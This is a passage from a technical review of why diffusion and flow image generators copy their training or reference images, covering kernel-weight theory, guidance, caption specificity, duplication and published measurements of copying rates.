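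Most of the other explanations are compatible because they explain different things. Training time and capacity determine how closely a network can approximate the exact field, the shells determine where it has to be close, and the architecture influences what it does elsewhere. Only the noisy-target explanation has lost most of its support, at least for images.

Marion and Wu consider the question of why large diffusion models do not memorise "largely resolved". In their view, developers stop training long before memorisation would begin, because the time it takes grows with the size of the training set. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026), a review of related methods, also attributes the absence of memorisation in practice to early stopping. Marion and Wu want researchers to study instead what networks learn before memorisation begins. In their own runs,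 for example, FID unexpectedly improved, worsened and then improved again during training. They found no cause, and the effect did not appear in similar experiments on ImageNet.

The evidence for early stopping is good for training sets of up to about 30,000 small images. Extending it to commercial generators is a conjecture, as Marion and Wu acknowledge. Larger training sets delay memorisation, but larger networks bring it forward. The rule describes when a network starts to memorise its training set in general and gives no guarantee for any particular image.

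## Generators that are given a few reference images

Large training sets and early stopping keep most trained networks from copying their training images, but neither stops a generator from copying the two or three reference images a user supplies at generation time. Whether it copies them depends on how it uses them and on what its training rewarded.

If a network is trained to restore the same image it receives as a reference, the best prediction is that reference, so a perfectly trained network would copy it. If the reference is a different picture of the same subject, or another sample from the same distribution, a copy would usually be wrong. The best prediction is then an average over the new images that the target could be.

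### Learned attention need not collapse

Smola trained a small transformer in the second way, drawing each target separately from the references. The transformer weighed the references with four attention heads. Each head multiplies the query q and the keys k_i by its own learned matrices, W_Q and W_K, and scores them by

(W_Q q) · (W_K k_i) / sqrt(d_k)

where d_k is the number of coordinates in which the head compares them. It equals the width of the network divided by the number of heads. Smola shows that such a head still performs kernel regression, with a learned kernel in place of the Gaussian one.

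According to Smola, the heads avoid collapse because each compares the references in fewer dimensions. By the threshold formula, the weights of 50 examples collapse twice as late in two dimensions as in 16. A head that compared the examples along only two directions could therefore average over several of them for longer.

On spherical shells in 8 dimensions, the learned heads avoided collapse. Late in the flow, their effective number of references ranged from about 6 to about 48, while the exact field's was about 1. The cosine similarity between the learned weights and the kernel weights fell from 0.91 at t = 0.1 to 0.13 at t = 0.9.

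Fewer dimensions can hardly be the reason in this experiment, though, because each of the four heads in the 128-wide network had 32 coordinates, more than the 8 in the data. A more likely reason is that the learned matrices also set the scale of the scores. The exact field's weights must sharpen as the bandwidth shrinks, but a trained head's weights need not sharpen at the same rate.

Smola also found that extra references reduced error more in networks with more heads. The error, measured as MMD^2, fell in proportion to m^(-α), where m is the number of references, and α rose with the number of heads. This does not show that more heads mean less copying, because α is 1 for a pure copier, higher than the 0.63 and 0.67 that Smola reports for trained networks on mixtures and shells in 8 dimensions.

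### What the IP-Adapter test measured

Smola then compared the attention weights in IP-Adapter with Gaussian kernel weights computed from the same queries and keys. He did this for each of 128 attention heads, using 50 images and five noise levels. The average rank correlation rose as the noise decreased, reaching 0.89 at the last step. At that step the correlation exceeded 0.9 in 56% of the heads, compared with 22% at the noisiest step.

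In *IP-Adapter* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the attention heads weigh four vectors, called tokens, that together describe one reference image. CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, first summarises the whole image as a single list of numbers, and a small trained network turns this list into the four tokens. If one token received all the weight, the head would pass on one part of the description of that image, so collapse in this sense would not select a stored image.

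The high correlation is also unsurprising if the keys have similar lengths, because distance and dot-product scores then rank the four tokens in the same order. Changing the bandwidth never changes the order of the kernel weights, so it cannot by itself raise a rank correlation, although Smola considers the rise consistent with a shrinking bandwidth. The test shows that IP-Adapter's attention has a kernel-like form, but not whether the outputs copy the reference.

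IP-Adapter's training rewards copying because Ye and colleagues used captioned images, where the only available reference is the image that the network has to restore. The encoding limits copying by losing detail. Many different pictures have nearly the same CLIP summary, so even a perfectly trained network would have to average over them. A system that encodes its references in more detail is less protected against copying.

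### Projecting the exact field onto learned directions

One recent method computes the exact empirical field from the references and then restricts it. Ingebrand, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2026), in *A Flow Matching Algorithm for Many-Shot Adaptation to Unseen Distributions*, call their approach Function Projection for Flow Matching. They train one network on many distributions to produce k basis fields g_1, ..., g_k. The velocity for any single distribution is a weighted sum of these fields:

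v(x, t) = c_1 g_1(x, t) + ... + c_k g_k(x, t)

The method adapts to a new distribution by using least squares on sample images to calculate the coefficients c that bring the sum closest to the velocities those images require. The network does not change.

The method has three variants. The static variant calculates one set of coefficients for the whole flow, the temporal variant calculates a new set at each flow time, and the dynamic variant calculates a new set at each flow time and each point. The dynamic variant first uses the kernel weights of the references to calculate the exact empirical velocity at the current noisy image, then finds the nearest velocity that the basis fields can produce there.

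Ingebrand and colleagues recognise that these weights tend to collapse onto one reference. They argue that the projection keeps the generator from following that reference, because the basis fields allow only directions that are generally useful for making images. How much this restricts the field depends on the number of basis fields. Their two-dimensional test used 99, so the projection changes almost nothing there and the dynamic variant is practically the exact field. This variant scored best of all the methods on an unseen spiral, with a precision of 0.93 against 0.39 for fine-tuning, as one would expect from a generator that returns its references.

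The researchers trained on 900 ImageNet classes and held out 100. For each held-out class, the methods received 128 images and generated 128 more, which the researchers compared with another 128 real images. The fine-tuning baseline used LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a network and leaves its original weights fixed.

| Method, on unseen classes | FID | Precision | Recall | Seconds per 128 images |
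|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 339.8 | 0.018 | 0.238 | 10.7 |
| Temporal | 212.8 | 0.252 | 0.354 | 20.8 |
| Dynamic | 130.2 | 0.433 | 0.545 | 14.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 222.4 | 0.264 | 0.261 | 607.5 |
| Real images | 76.4 | 0.693 | 0.676 | – |

The dynamic variant scores best of the generators in the table. However, a generator that returned its 128 references unchanged would beat every method tested, because its scores would roughly match the last row, which compares one set of real photographs with another.

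The outputs suggest that the dynamic variant partly copies its reference images. Ingebrand and colleagues write that it "largely reconstructs the images provided in context", with minor visual changes, and they recommend the temporal variant for images. The projection was less restrictive here than the number of pixels would suggest. They used 512 basis fields and treated each 1,024-value channel of the latent separately, so the fields could span up to half of the available directions.

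Their own measurement of copying is evidence against this. They divided the median distance from generated images to the references by the median distance from held-out real images to the references. The ratio was 1.035, whereas a ratio well below 1 would indicate copying. Of the generated images, 7.5% were closer to the references than the closest 5% of real images, which they describe as slight overfitting. A median can miss a minority of copies, and a damaged reconstruction may be far from its original by some measures of distance. Still, if most outputs reconstructed a reference, the ratio should have been lower. The two findings are hard to reconcile, and the visual comparison covers only six classes.

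The training procedure gives a reason to expect copying, because it makes each noisy image from one of the references that the dynamic variant then averages over. Once the weights collapse onto that reference, the exact velocity already points to the correct image. Ingebrand and colleagues removed that reference from the average in a test on handwritten digits. For the unseen digit, recall fell from 0.84 to 0.64, while precision and FID barely changed. The drop could mean that the model copied less, since returning every reference gives high recall, or that its output was less varied. They did not report how close the generated digits were to the references.

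### Adding the average of the references to an existing model

Curvo and colleagues call their method for steering FLUX.2-klein Reference-Mean Guidance. It replaces the finished image that the model predicts with a blend:

(1 - γ) × the model's prediction + γ × the weighted average of the references

If γ were 1 throughout the flow, the model's prediction would not be used, and the path would end on one of the references. Curvo and colleagues instead set γ = γ_0 (1 - t)^2, where γ_0 is the chosen strength. For γ_0 = 1, the references determine the whole prediction at the start, a quarter of it halfway through and 2% of it just before t = 0.85, when guidance stops and the model completes the picture alone.

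They also soften the weights by dividing the exponent in each kernel term by a temperature of sqrt(d), where d is the number of latent coordinates. This has the same effect as multiplying the bandwidth by the fourth root of d.

Softening only delays collapse, as a calculation for idealised data shows. The data have 65,536 independent coordinates with a spread of 1, and the noisy image is not heading for any particular reference. At t = 0.5 the exponents of the references typically vary by about 400, so one reference has all the weight. Softening divides the exponents by 256, the square root of 65,536. This reduces the variation to about 1.6, and several of 20 references keep a noticeable share. By t = 0.85 the softened exponents vary by about 40, and the weights have collapsed. The method therefore also needs guidance that fades and stops.

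Curvo and colleagues checked for copying on GenEval, a test of whether images contain the requested objects, colours, counts and positions. They generated 2,212 images with guidance and 20 references per prompt, then compared each image with its references using SSCD, a network trained to detect copied images.

| | Without references | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity to the closest reference | 0.342 | 0.525 |
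| 95th percentile of that similarity | 0.608 | 0.711 |
| Share of outputs above 0.85 | 0% | 0% |
| Variety among outputs for one prompt | 100% | 71% |
| GenEval score | 80.1 | 91.2 |

They inspected the closest pairs by eye and found no direct copies. The comparison with unguided outputs is more informative than any single threshold, because at the 0.6 threshold that Marion and Wu used for CIFAR-10, more than 5% of the unguided outputs would count as copies of pictures the model had never received. Guidance clearly moves the outputs towards the references, but there is no sign that it reproduces one at the default settings.

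The generator reproduces whatever the references have in common. For prompts about positions and counts, Curvo and colleagues made the references by tiling pictures of single objects, and the white borders between the tiles appeared in the outputs. Averaging the references would be expected to have this effect, since it blurs the features that differ and keeps those they share.

There is less evidence about guidance that stays strong late in the flow. Curvo and colleagues say that it tends to bring outputs close to individual references, as the theory predicts. But when they tested a constant γ, the problems they described above a strength of about 1 were oversaturated colours and distorted shapes. They give no similarity scores for these runs, and all of the runs still stopped guidance at t = 0.85.

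Most users supply fewer than 20 references, and the weights offer less protection with so few. With one reference, softening has no effect, and only the fading and the cut-off remain. Curvo and colleagues varied the number of references from 1 to 128 and found that outputs became more varied as the number rose, with the largest increase from one reference to two. They did not measure how similar the outputs were to a single reference.

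They also trained a related model, Semi-Parametric Guidance, that learns how to weigh its references. It compares small patches of the noisy image with patches of the references, averages the reference patches and passes the result to a second network that adds detail. During training, each noisy image is made from one member of the reference set and the model receives only the other members, so it cannot lower its error by returning the original.

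On animal portraits, this model's FID was 23.3, compared with 23.1 for a similar model without references. It produced cats when given only cat references and dogs when given only dog references. Curvo and colleagues describe the outputs as visibly distinct from their nearest references, but they base this on example pictures, and the similar FID is no evidence against copying. The averaged patches alone gave only coarse structure, so the fine detail must come from the second network.

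### Fine-tuning on a few pictures

A user can also train the generator further on pictures of a subject, instead of supplying them as references at generation time. DreamBooth adjusts the network's parameters, while Textual Inversion keeps them fixed and learns a new "word" for the subject. The pictures are then part of the training set, so if the generator reproduces one, it has memorised it.

A generator fine-tuned on only a few pictures starts to memorise them early. If it began to copy after about 300 training steps per image, as Bonnaire and colleagues' networks did, copying would begin after about 300 steps with one picture and about 38,000 with 128. This estimate is rough, because Bonnaire and colleagues trained small networks from scratch. It is consistent with Ingebrand and colleagues' ImageNet test, where fine-tuning for 1,000 steps on 128 pictures gave outputs much like those of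 the temporal variant.

*Single Image Iterative Subject-driven Generation and Editing* (2025) shows that DreamBooth, when given a single picture, produced outputs that had little variety and closely resembled the subject as photographed. In another example, the prompt placed a plush toy in Paris, and most existing methods overfitted to the input picture. Textual Inversion did not, but it failed to capture the toy's appearance. These are selected examples from a paper that proposes a competing method, so they show that the problem occurs but not how often.

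### Keeping the subject without copying the photograph

These systems are meant to produce images that somewhat resemble the reference. *DSH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for generating a given subject in new scenes, requires an output to preserve the subject's details and follow the prompt. An exact copy of the reference preserves the details perfectly but doesn't follow the prompt, unless the prompt describes the same photograph.

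Developers often measure the first requirement by comparing CLIP or DINO features of the output and the reference. *Dimension-Reduction Attack! Video Generative Models are Experts on Controllable Image Synthesis* (2025) warns that the background strongly affects both scores. *A Threshold-Free Visual-Semantic Matching Metric for Evaluating Consistency in Subject-Driven Image Generation* (2026) compared such scores with the actual consistency of the subject in 80 pairs of images. The correlation was 0.01 for CLIP and 0.11 for DINOv2. A high score can therefore come from a copied background and is weak evidence that the subject is right.

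Faces allow a better test, because recognition networks can compare two photographs of the same person. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *WithAnyone*, assembled 435 cases, each with a real target photograph of one to four people, a prompt describing it and a separate reference photograph of each person. The generator receives the prompt and the references but not the target. Let θ be the angle between the feature lists of two faces, which is smaller for more similar faces. Their copy-paste score is

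(θ between output and target - θ between output and reference) / θ between target and reference

The score is 1 if the output face matches the reference exactly and -1 if it matches the target. A new photograph of the same person should on average be equally similar to both, so it should score about 0.

In cases with one person, the average similarity between the two real photographs, the target and the reference, was 0.521. Xu and colleagues tested 14 existing systems on these cases, and 10 produced faces whose similarity to the reference was higher than this. The table shows some of these systems and the one that Xu and colleagues built.

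| System | Similarity to reference | Similarity to target | Copy-paste score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMO | 0.732 | 0.458 | 0.359 |
| InstantID | 0.734 | 0.464 | 0.337 |
| DreamO | 0.694 | 0.454 | 0.303 |
| GPT-4o | 0.579 | 0.425 | 0.178 |
| WithAnyone | 0.578 | 0.460 | 0.144 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 0.408 | 0.324 | 0.099 |

A low copy-paste score is good only if the face is still recognisable. FLUX.1 Kontext has one of the lowest scores, but its faces don't closely resemble either photograph. Among earlier systems, those that preserved identity better also copied more. WithAnyone was an exception, matching the target almost as well as InstantID with less than half the copy-paste score. *AnyPhoto* (2026), a later system for pictures of several people, reports a score of 0.186 on the same benchmark.

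These numbers describe only faces. A system can repeat the expression, angle and lighting of a reference face in a new scene, and a search for near-identical images would not flag the result as a copy. The scores are therefore evidence that many systems reproduce too much of the reference, but not that they output the reference image itself.

Xu and colleagues attribute most of the problem to training with the same image as both reference and target. Developers usually have no other choice because collections with several photographs of each person are rare. To train WithAnyone, Xu and colleagues gathered about 500,000 group photographs, with separate reference pictures of the people in them. After an initial phase of ordinary reconstruction, they replaced half of the training samples with pairs of different photographs. They also changed the training loss, so the improvement is not due to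 the pairs alone.

The amount of detail in the encoding also matters. Many recent systems give the network the reference's full latent, which holds far more detail than IP-Adapter's four tokens. *Squeezing Capacity from Multimodal Large Language Models for Subject-driven Generation* (Zheng, Misraa et al., 2026) links this practice to outputs that repeat the subject in an identical pose. *MorphSIG* (2026) also names fine detail taken directly from the reference as a major cause.

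Zheng and colleagues address this by withholding the reference's detail until the middle of the flow. Early on, their system uses only a description of the reference and the prompt, produced by a multimodal language model, which processes text and images together. It then adds the latent, which carries the detail, and uses the latent alone at the end. Reference-Mean Guidance does almost the reverse, using its references most at the start and dropping them at the end. The difference makes sense because Reference-Mean Guidance pulls the whole picture towards an average that eventually becomes a single reference. In Zheng and colleagues' system, the pose and layout are largely settled before the latent is added, so its detail can restore the subject's appearance without also imposing the original pose.

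## How captions and labels can single out one training image

Labels and captions, unlike reference images, refer to pictures that the network trained on. Conditioning shrinks the set of images the model averages over, which is the last step in the argument for copying. Gu and colleagues showed this algebraically for the exact solution with class labels. The formula for the weighted average stays the same, but the sums run only over the training images with the requested label, so all other images get a weight of zero.

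The exact solution copies a training image whatever the label, but the label affects which images can come out and how early in the flow the path settles on one. For data with an effective dimension of 32 and a spread of 1, the threshold formula gives a collapse time of about 0.54 for a million images and 0.42 for a label that a thousand of them share. When a caption belongs to only one image, the collapse time is 0, and the exact field leads straight to that image, as it does to a single reference.

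The 0.42 figure assumes that the thousand images vary as much as the million do, but images in a real class resemble one another. If their spread were half as large, collapse would come at about 0.60, later than for the whole set. A meaningful label can therefore delay collapse, unlike a unique caption.

### A second bandwidth, for captions

This solution, taken literally, is useless for new prompts, because there are no images to average unless the prompt exactly matches a training caption. A usable model also has to draw on images whose captions are similar to the prompt, and a second kernel describes how.

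Suppose that an encoder turns each caption into a vector c_i, and that training adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation b to this vector before the model receives it. By Bayes' rule, the exact weights for a request c are then proportional to

exp(-||z - s_i||^2 / (2h^2)) × exp(-||c - c_i||^2 / (2b^2))

The left-hand factor compares images and the right-hand factor compares captions. The image bandwidth h shrinks to zero during the flow, while the caption bandwidth b stays fixed. At t = 0 the image factor is the same for every example, so the weights depend only on the captions.

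For example, suppose the training set has 1,000 images, the request repeats one of their captions word for word, and the other 999 captions are each at a distance of 1 from the request.

| Caption bandwidth b | Weight of the requested image at t = 0 | Effective number of examples at t = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 961 |
| 0.3 | 21% | 23 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 1.8 |
| 0.2 | 99.6% | 1.0 |

With b = 0.5 the model starts from a blend of nearly the whole training set, while with b = 0.2 the weights have collapsed before generation begins. The exact field still ends on a stored image in every row, and the middle column also gives the share of outputs that reproduce the requested image. With a new prompt, a small b likewise puts nearly all the weight on the image whose caption is nearest.

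In a trained network, the text encoder and the layers that use its output take the place of b. Two captions share more if the encoder puts their vectors close together and the network's predictions change slowly between them. Each class label, by contrast, usually has its own learned vector with no built-in similarity to any other, which corresponds to a small b.

### Random labels and unique labels

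To test the effect of labels, Gu and colleagues trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with no labels, with the ten true classes, and with a different label for every image. They again trained for ten times the usual number of passes and applied the one-third rule.

| Training images | No labels | Ten true classes | One label per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 92.1% | 96.6% | 100% |
| 3,000 | 34.6% | 55.6% | 99.9% |
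| 5,000 | 9.0% | 23.0% | 99.7% |

In experiments by Gu and colleagues, dividing the training set by label was enough to increase copying, even when the labels were random. The network copied about as much with ten randomly assigned labels as with the true ones. With 5,000 images, the share of copies rose from about 10% with a single label to over 90% with 1,000 random labels, an average of five images per label. With 2,000 portraits, it rose from about 20% to over 90% with 400 random labels, again an average of five images each.

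They then gave each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images its own label, and more than 65% of the network's outputs were copies. Without labels, the same number of images had been enough to prevent any copying during 12,000 passes through the data.

Gu and colleagues suggest that unique labels tie each image strongly to its condition. A more specific explanation comes from the exact field. For a unique label, the field is (s - x)/(1 - t), which lacks the abrupt changes that, according to Bonnaire and colleagues, delay copying. The network only has to learn which image goes with which label, and this may be fairly easy because each label has its own vector. Neither group tested this explanation.

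The same results show that a labelled network behaves very differently from a set of separate networks, one per class. With 5,000 images in ten classes, each separate network would train on about 500 images and would presumably copy at least as much as the unlabelled network trained on 1,000, which copied 92%. The labelled network copied 23%, a rate between those of unlabelled networks trained on 3,000 and 4,000 images. The ten labels therefore had roughly the same effect as removing 1,000 to 2,000 images, whereas the exact solution would leave out 4,500 for each request.

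### How specific a caption has to be

Captions had the same effect as labels when Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. In some runs they captioned every image "a picture", and in others "a picture of" followed by its class. With 400 images, 22% of outputs were copies of training images under the shared caption and 47% under the class captions. With 1,000 images the figures were 2.9% and 10.7%, and with 2,000 both were below 0.3%. These runs updated the whole denoising network. When they used LoRA at a low rank instead, they found no copies under either type of caption.

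In *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023) compared captions ranging from one fixed caption for all images to a different random caption for each. Class captions and descriptive captions fell in between. The descriptive captions were either the image's original caption or one written by BLIP, a captioning network. The fixed caption led to the least copying. They concluded that highly specific captions act like "keys into the memory of the diffusion model".

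However, the BLIP captions led to the most copying, even though the random captions had nothing in common with one another. This departs from the exact solution, under which any unique caption would be enough to single out its image. It also differs from Gu and colleagues' finding that random labels cause as much copying as true ones. The encoder may explain the difference. Somepalli and colleagues kept it frozen in this comparison, so the random captions passed through an encoder built for ordinary language. Gu and colleagues' labels had vectors that could adapt during training.

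Generated images became more similar to the training images when Somepalli and colleagues trained the text encoder as well. One possible reason is that training moves the vectors of different captions apart, which amounts to reducing b. But they report the rise for every type of caption, including a single caption shared by all the images, which leaves no vectors to separate. The extra trainable parameters therefore probably matter too.

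### A strong response to the caption

Under the exact solution, a caption that singles out one image should have an unusually large effect on the prediction. At t = 0, the prediction without a caption is the mean of the training set, and a unique caption moves it to the captioned image. If n unrelated images share a label, the prediction is their average, and its distance from the overall mean shrinks in proportion to 1/sqrt(n). A unique caption therefore changes the prediction ten times as much as a random label shared by 100 images.

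*Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) detects memorisation in trained networks by measuring how much the prompt changes the predicted noise. Prompts that return memorised images change it much more than ordinary prompts do. The test remains precise with few images per prompt and few sampling steps, and it does not require access to the training set.

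Researchers also score how much each word in a caption contributes. A few words can be enough to recall an image, so the whole caption need not be unique. *Classifier-Free Guidance inside the Attraction Basin May Cause Memorization* (Jain, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) reports that in memorised Stable Diffusion prompts, these words are often the names of celebrities or films.

### What guidance adds

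Classifier-free guidance amplifies the same response. The network can predict with and without text because developers replace some captions with an empty one during training. If m_c and m_0 are the images it predicts with and without the caption, the guided prediction is

m_0 + g (m_c - m_0)

where g equals 1 + w in the notation used earlier. Setting g to 1 turns guidance off, and 7.5 is a common value for Stable Diffusion. If the network has memorised the captioned image s, the guided prediction at the start is the training mean plus 7.5 times the difference between s and that mean. It points towards s but goes far beyond it.

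Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, observed this overshoot in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and two related models. For the main experiment they took 436 captions from the training data, some known to return training images, and generated 50 images per caption without guidance (g = 1) and 50 with it (g = 7.5). Without guidance, predictions throughout generation were closer to the paired training image for memorised captions than for other captions. With guidance, the first prediction for a memorised caption had nearly the same direction as the training image but was too large, so its error was greater than for ordinary captions. The finished images still resembled the training images more closely than those made without guidance.

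Kim and colleagues conclude that overfitting alone cannot explain memorisation. This is easier to accept if one distinguishes memorisation from regurgitation. The small errors at g = 1 are what one expects from a network that has memorised those images. Guidance is not used in training, so it cannot put an image into the parameters, but it can make a memorised image more likely to appear.

In a calculation for idealised data, guidance singles out the captioned image within two steps. The calculation assumes 50,000 images with 3,072 independent values each, exact predictions and 50 equal steps. After one step without guidance, the captioned image has about 0.004% of the weight in the average that ignores the caption. With g = 7.5, it has about 13% after one step and practically all of it after two. From then on the network would finish the image even without the caption. A revised version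 of Kim and colleagues' paper derives a general form of this kind of effect, in which the push from the prompt at one step changes what the network predicts without the prompt at the next. It also corrects the size of the overshoot. The 2025 version gave the first prediction as g times the training image, which holds only if the mean of the training set is close to zero.

Their best-known number, a correlation of 0.92, is less persuasive. They fitted each half-finished image as a mixture of the training image and the starting noise, added up the training image's share over all steps, and correlated this sum with their copying score. The sum includes the last steps, where a large share of the training image only means that the output is a copy, so the correlation would be high whether or not the early steps were responsible.

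Jain and colleagues provided better evidence by switching guidance on late. In one example, Stable Diffusion returned the same memorised picture if guidance began after 11 of the 50 steps (flow time of about 0.18), and a new picture if it began after 12 (about 0.19). They also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 10,000 captioned images from LAION, the web collection used to train the original model. In this model, the change came halfway through the steps, at about t = 0.38. Delaying guidance until then lowered the 95th percentile of similarity to the training images from 0.65 to 0.29.

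Some captions still reproduce their training images without early guidance. On 500 prompts that the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 had memorised, the intervention reduced the average similarity from 0.55 to 0.30 but the 95th percentile only from 0.93 to 0.87. Smaller models can also copy without guidance. Marion and Wu gave their CIFAR-10 networks class labels but no guidance, and the networks still copied after enough training.

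*Memorization Control in Diffusion Models from Denoising-Centric Perspective* (Vu, Do and colleagues, 2026) questions whether predictions made so close to pure noise are informative enough to steer the output, because training gives them little weight. The weight is indeed small when a network predicts noise, as Stable Diffusion 1.4 does, because training multiplies the squared error in the implied image by t^2/(1 - t)^2, which is nearly zero at the start of generation. But Kim and colleagues' first-step predictions for memorised captions already looked like the training images, so even this weak training signal had been enough for those captions.

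For a network that predicts velocity, the multiplier is 1/(1 - t)^2, which is 2,500 times larger at t = 0.02. Flow models may therefore learn to recall an image from its caption at the first step more readily than Stable Diffusion did. Kim and colleagues list flow models as future work. Shah, Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) offer theoretical evidence that diffusion models need to memorise only at low noise, where they add fine detail, so recall at the first step may be avoidable.

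### Why most captions do not return their image

LAION contains billions of images, each paired with text from the web page where it appeared. If a unique caption were enough to make a model return its training image, a huge number of these captions would do so. Kim and colleagues' ordinary prompts test this directly, because they too came from the training data and had a known paired image. Under the exact solution, the paired image's share of the mixture would rise steadily during generation. Without guidance, it rose close to the theoretical schedule for memorised prompts, but it stayed near zero throughout for ordinary prompts.

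A network uses the same parameters for all captions, so an update that brings its prediction for one caption closer to a particular image also changes its predictions for similar captions, whose images are different. Until training has separated these captions, the network predicts something like the average of their images, as the exact solution would with a wide caption bandwidth. Separating them takes training time and capacity. It is easier for an image that the network has seen often, which is why duplicated images are a frequent source of copies.

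Jain and colleagues' fine-tuning runs fit this account. After fine-tuning on 10,000 LAION images, Stable Diffusion returned near-copies of training images for a large share of captions. After fine-tuning on 100,000, the outputs resembled the training images in style but were not always copies, and the 95th percentile of similarity fell from 0.65 to 0.40. Both sets of captions came from the same source, so they were presumably about as specific. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of captions. If both runs had the same number of steps, the network trained on each image in the larger set a tenth as often.

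## Evidence that image generators reproduce training images

Most training captions do not make a generator reproduce the image they were paired with, but some do. Since 2022, researchers have tried to measure how often this happens, and their rates for Stable Diffusion 1.4 alone range from about 0.03% to 69%. Most of that spread comes from differences in which prompts they chose and what they counted as a copy.

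### Two searches of Stable Diffusion

In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022) drew 9,000 captions at random from Stable Diffusion's training data and generated one image for each. They compared every output with 12 million training images using the copy-detection network SSCD. SSCD converts each image into a feature vector and measures similarity as the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so identical images score 1. About 170 outputs, or 1.88%, scored above 0.5 against some training image. Some repeated a whole scene, others only an object or a background.

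Somepalli and colleagues consider 1.88% an underestimate, because the 12 million images were less than 0.6% of the training data. But an image that scores above 0.5 is not always a copy. When they generated 100,000 images with a model trained on ImageNet, scores reached almost 0.65, yet they found no exact copies among the closest pairs they inspected.

In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini and colleagues (2023) looked for near-exact copies, using the prompts most likely to produce them. They searched 160 million training images for near-duplicates, took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images, and generated 500 pictures from each caption, 175 million in all. Different starting noise normally gives different pictures, so if at least 10 of the 500 were nearly identical, they treated the result as a suspected copy and compared it with the training images.

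Their measure was the typical difference between matching pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1:

distance = sqrt(sum over i of (a_i - b_i)^2 / d)

Here a and b are the two pictures and d is the number of values in each. An output counted as a copy if this distance was at most 0.15. For comparison, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02. They recovered 94 training images by this rule and another 13 by inspecting the 1,000 strongest candidates by eye. They give the total as 109, although the two counts sum to 107. On either total, only about one caption in 3,200 returned its image. In 58% of the recovered images, the main subject was a recognisable person.

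Nasr and colleagues then tested Imagen, a Google model with more than twice as many parameters, on its 1,000 most duplicated captions. It reproduced a training image for 23 of them. They conclude that Imagen memorises more than Stable Diffusion, but the two rates are not directly comparable, because the list of 350,000 captions used for Stable Diffusion reaches much further down the ranking of duplicates. Their test on unusual images is a fairer comparison. Imagen reproduced three of the 500 training images least like any others, all of which occurred only once in its training set, while Stable Diffusion reproduced none of its 10,000 most unusual images. Nasr and colleagues attribute the difference to Imagen's larger network, longer training and smaller training set, all of which also make memorisation begin earlier in small-scale experiments.

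### How the measure changes the rate

A fixed limit on pixel distance works badly for small or plain pictures. Nasr and colleagues trained 16 diffusion models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and generated about a million images. With a limit of 0.05, nearly all the outputs flagged as copies were blue skies and green landscapes, which are close to many training images. So they compared each output's distance to the nearest training image with its average distance to the 50 nearest, and counted it as a copy only if the nearest was unusually close by comparison. They found copies of 1,280 different training images this way, 2.5% of the data set.

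Gu and colleagues, by contrast, found no copies among 10,000 outputs of a model trained on all of CIFAR-10. Sample size explains part of the difference. Nasr and colleagues also tested two published diffusion models trained on the full set and recovered 232 and 301 training images from about a million outputs each. If each image came up only once, a sample of 10,000 would contain two or three copies on average and could contain none. The one-third rule that Gu and colleagues used also misses copies of images that appear more than once in the training set, whereas an average over 50 neighbours hardly changes when one of them is a duplicate.

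Measures that compare whole pictures can miss composites, such as an output that combines a car from one photograph with a tree from another. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the two photographs is at most the sum of their distances to the output. If the photographs have nothing in common, they are far apart, so the output must be far from at least one of them. A mosaic of training patches, which Kamb and Ganguli's theory predicts, could therefore pass as new. Somepalli and colleagues tried comparing features piece by piece and keeping the best match, which found a wider range of copied material. When Nasr and colleagues compared outputs with one another, they instead cut each picture into 16 tiles and kept the worst match, so that a shared grey background would not count.

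The copying rate measured for the same model and captions depends on how copying is defined. In 2023 Webster published 500 captions suspected of returning training images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and many later studies use them. Kim and No (2026) report in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* that Webster labelled 345 of the 500 (69%) as some form of copying, but only 86 (17%) as near-identical copies of the captioned image. They add that some of the other captions produce copies only with particular starting noise, or return a different training image from the intended one. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) kept only the captions whose outputs scored above 0.7 on SSCD, which left 215 (43%).

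### Why duplicated images come back

The kernel weights give a simple reason why duplicates matter. If the stored set contains k copies of an image, the image has k equal terms in the weighted average. The exact field then ends on it in k out of N paths, where N counts every copy. Repeating the calculation for the collapse threshold with k terms in place of one gives

h = σ / sqrt((N/k)^(2/d) - 1)

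An image stored k times in a set of N has the same collapse threshold as an image stored once in a set of N/k, so the path commits to a duplicated image earlier. For 160 million images with an effective dimension of 32 and a spread of 1, the collapse time is 0.60 for an image stored once, 0.55 for one stored 100 times and 0.48 for one stored 10,000 times. Only duplication relative to the other images matters. As Somepalli and colleagues point out, repeating every image 1,000 times should give the same model if the number of training updates stays the same.

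Captions make the effect much larger. In the earlier example with 1,000 captioned images and a caption bandwidth of 0.5, a request that exactly repeated one caption gave that caption's image only 0.7% of the weight at the start of the flow. If the set held 100 copies of that image under the same caption, the copies together would have 43%. A model that blurs similar captions together can therefore still single out a heavily duplicated image.

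Nearly all the images that Nasr and colleagues recovered from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set. This is weak evidence about duplication, because they searched only among duplicated images. Somepalli and colleagues sampled captions at random, and their results link duplication to close copying but not to mild resemblance. When an output's similarity score with a training image was above 0.5, that training image had 34.1 copies on average, compared with 11.6 for a randomly chosen training image. For outputs in general, regardless of similarity, the closest training image had only 3.1 copies on average.

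Copying increases more abruptly with duplication in trained networks than in the exact field. With a set of 10,000 images, the exact field would return a picture stored once about ten times in 100,000 samples. In López Amado and colleagues' experiment with sets of about that size, pictures repeated fewer than about eight times never appeared. The network also trains more often on images with more copies, which the kernel weights don't account for.

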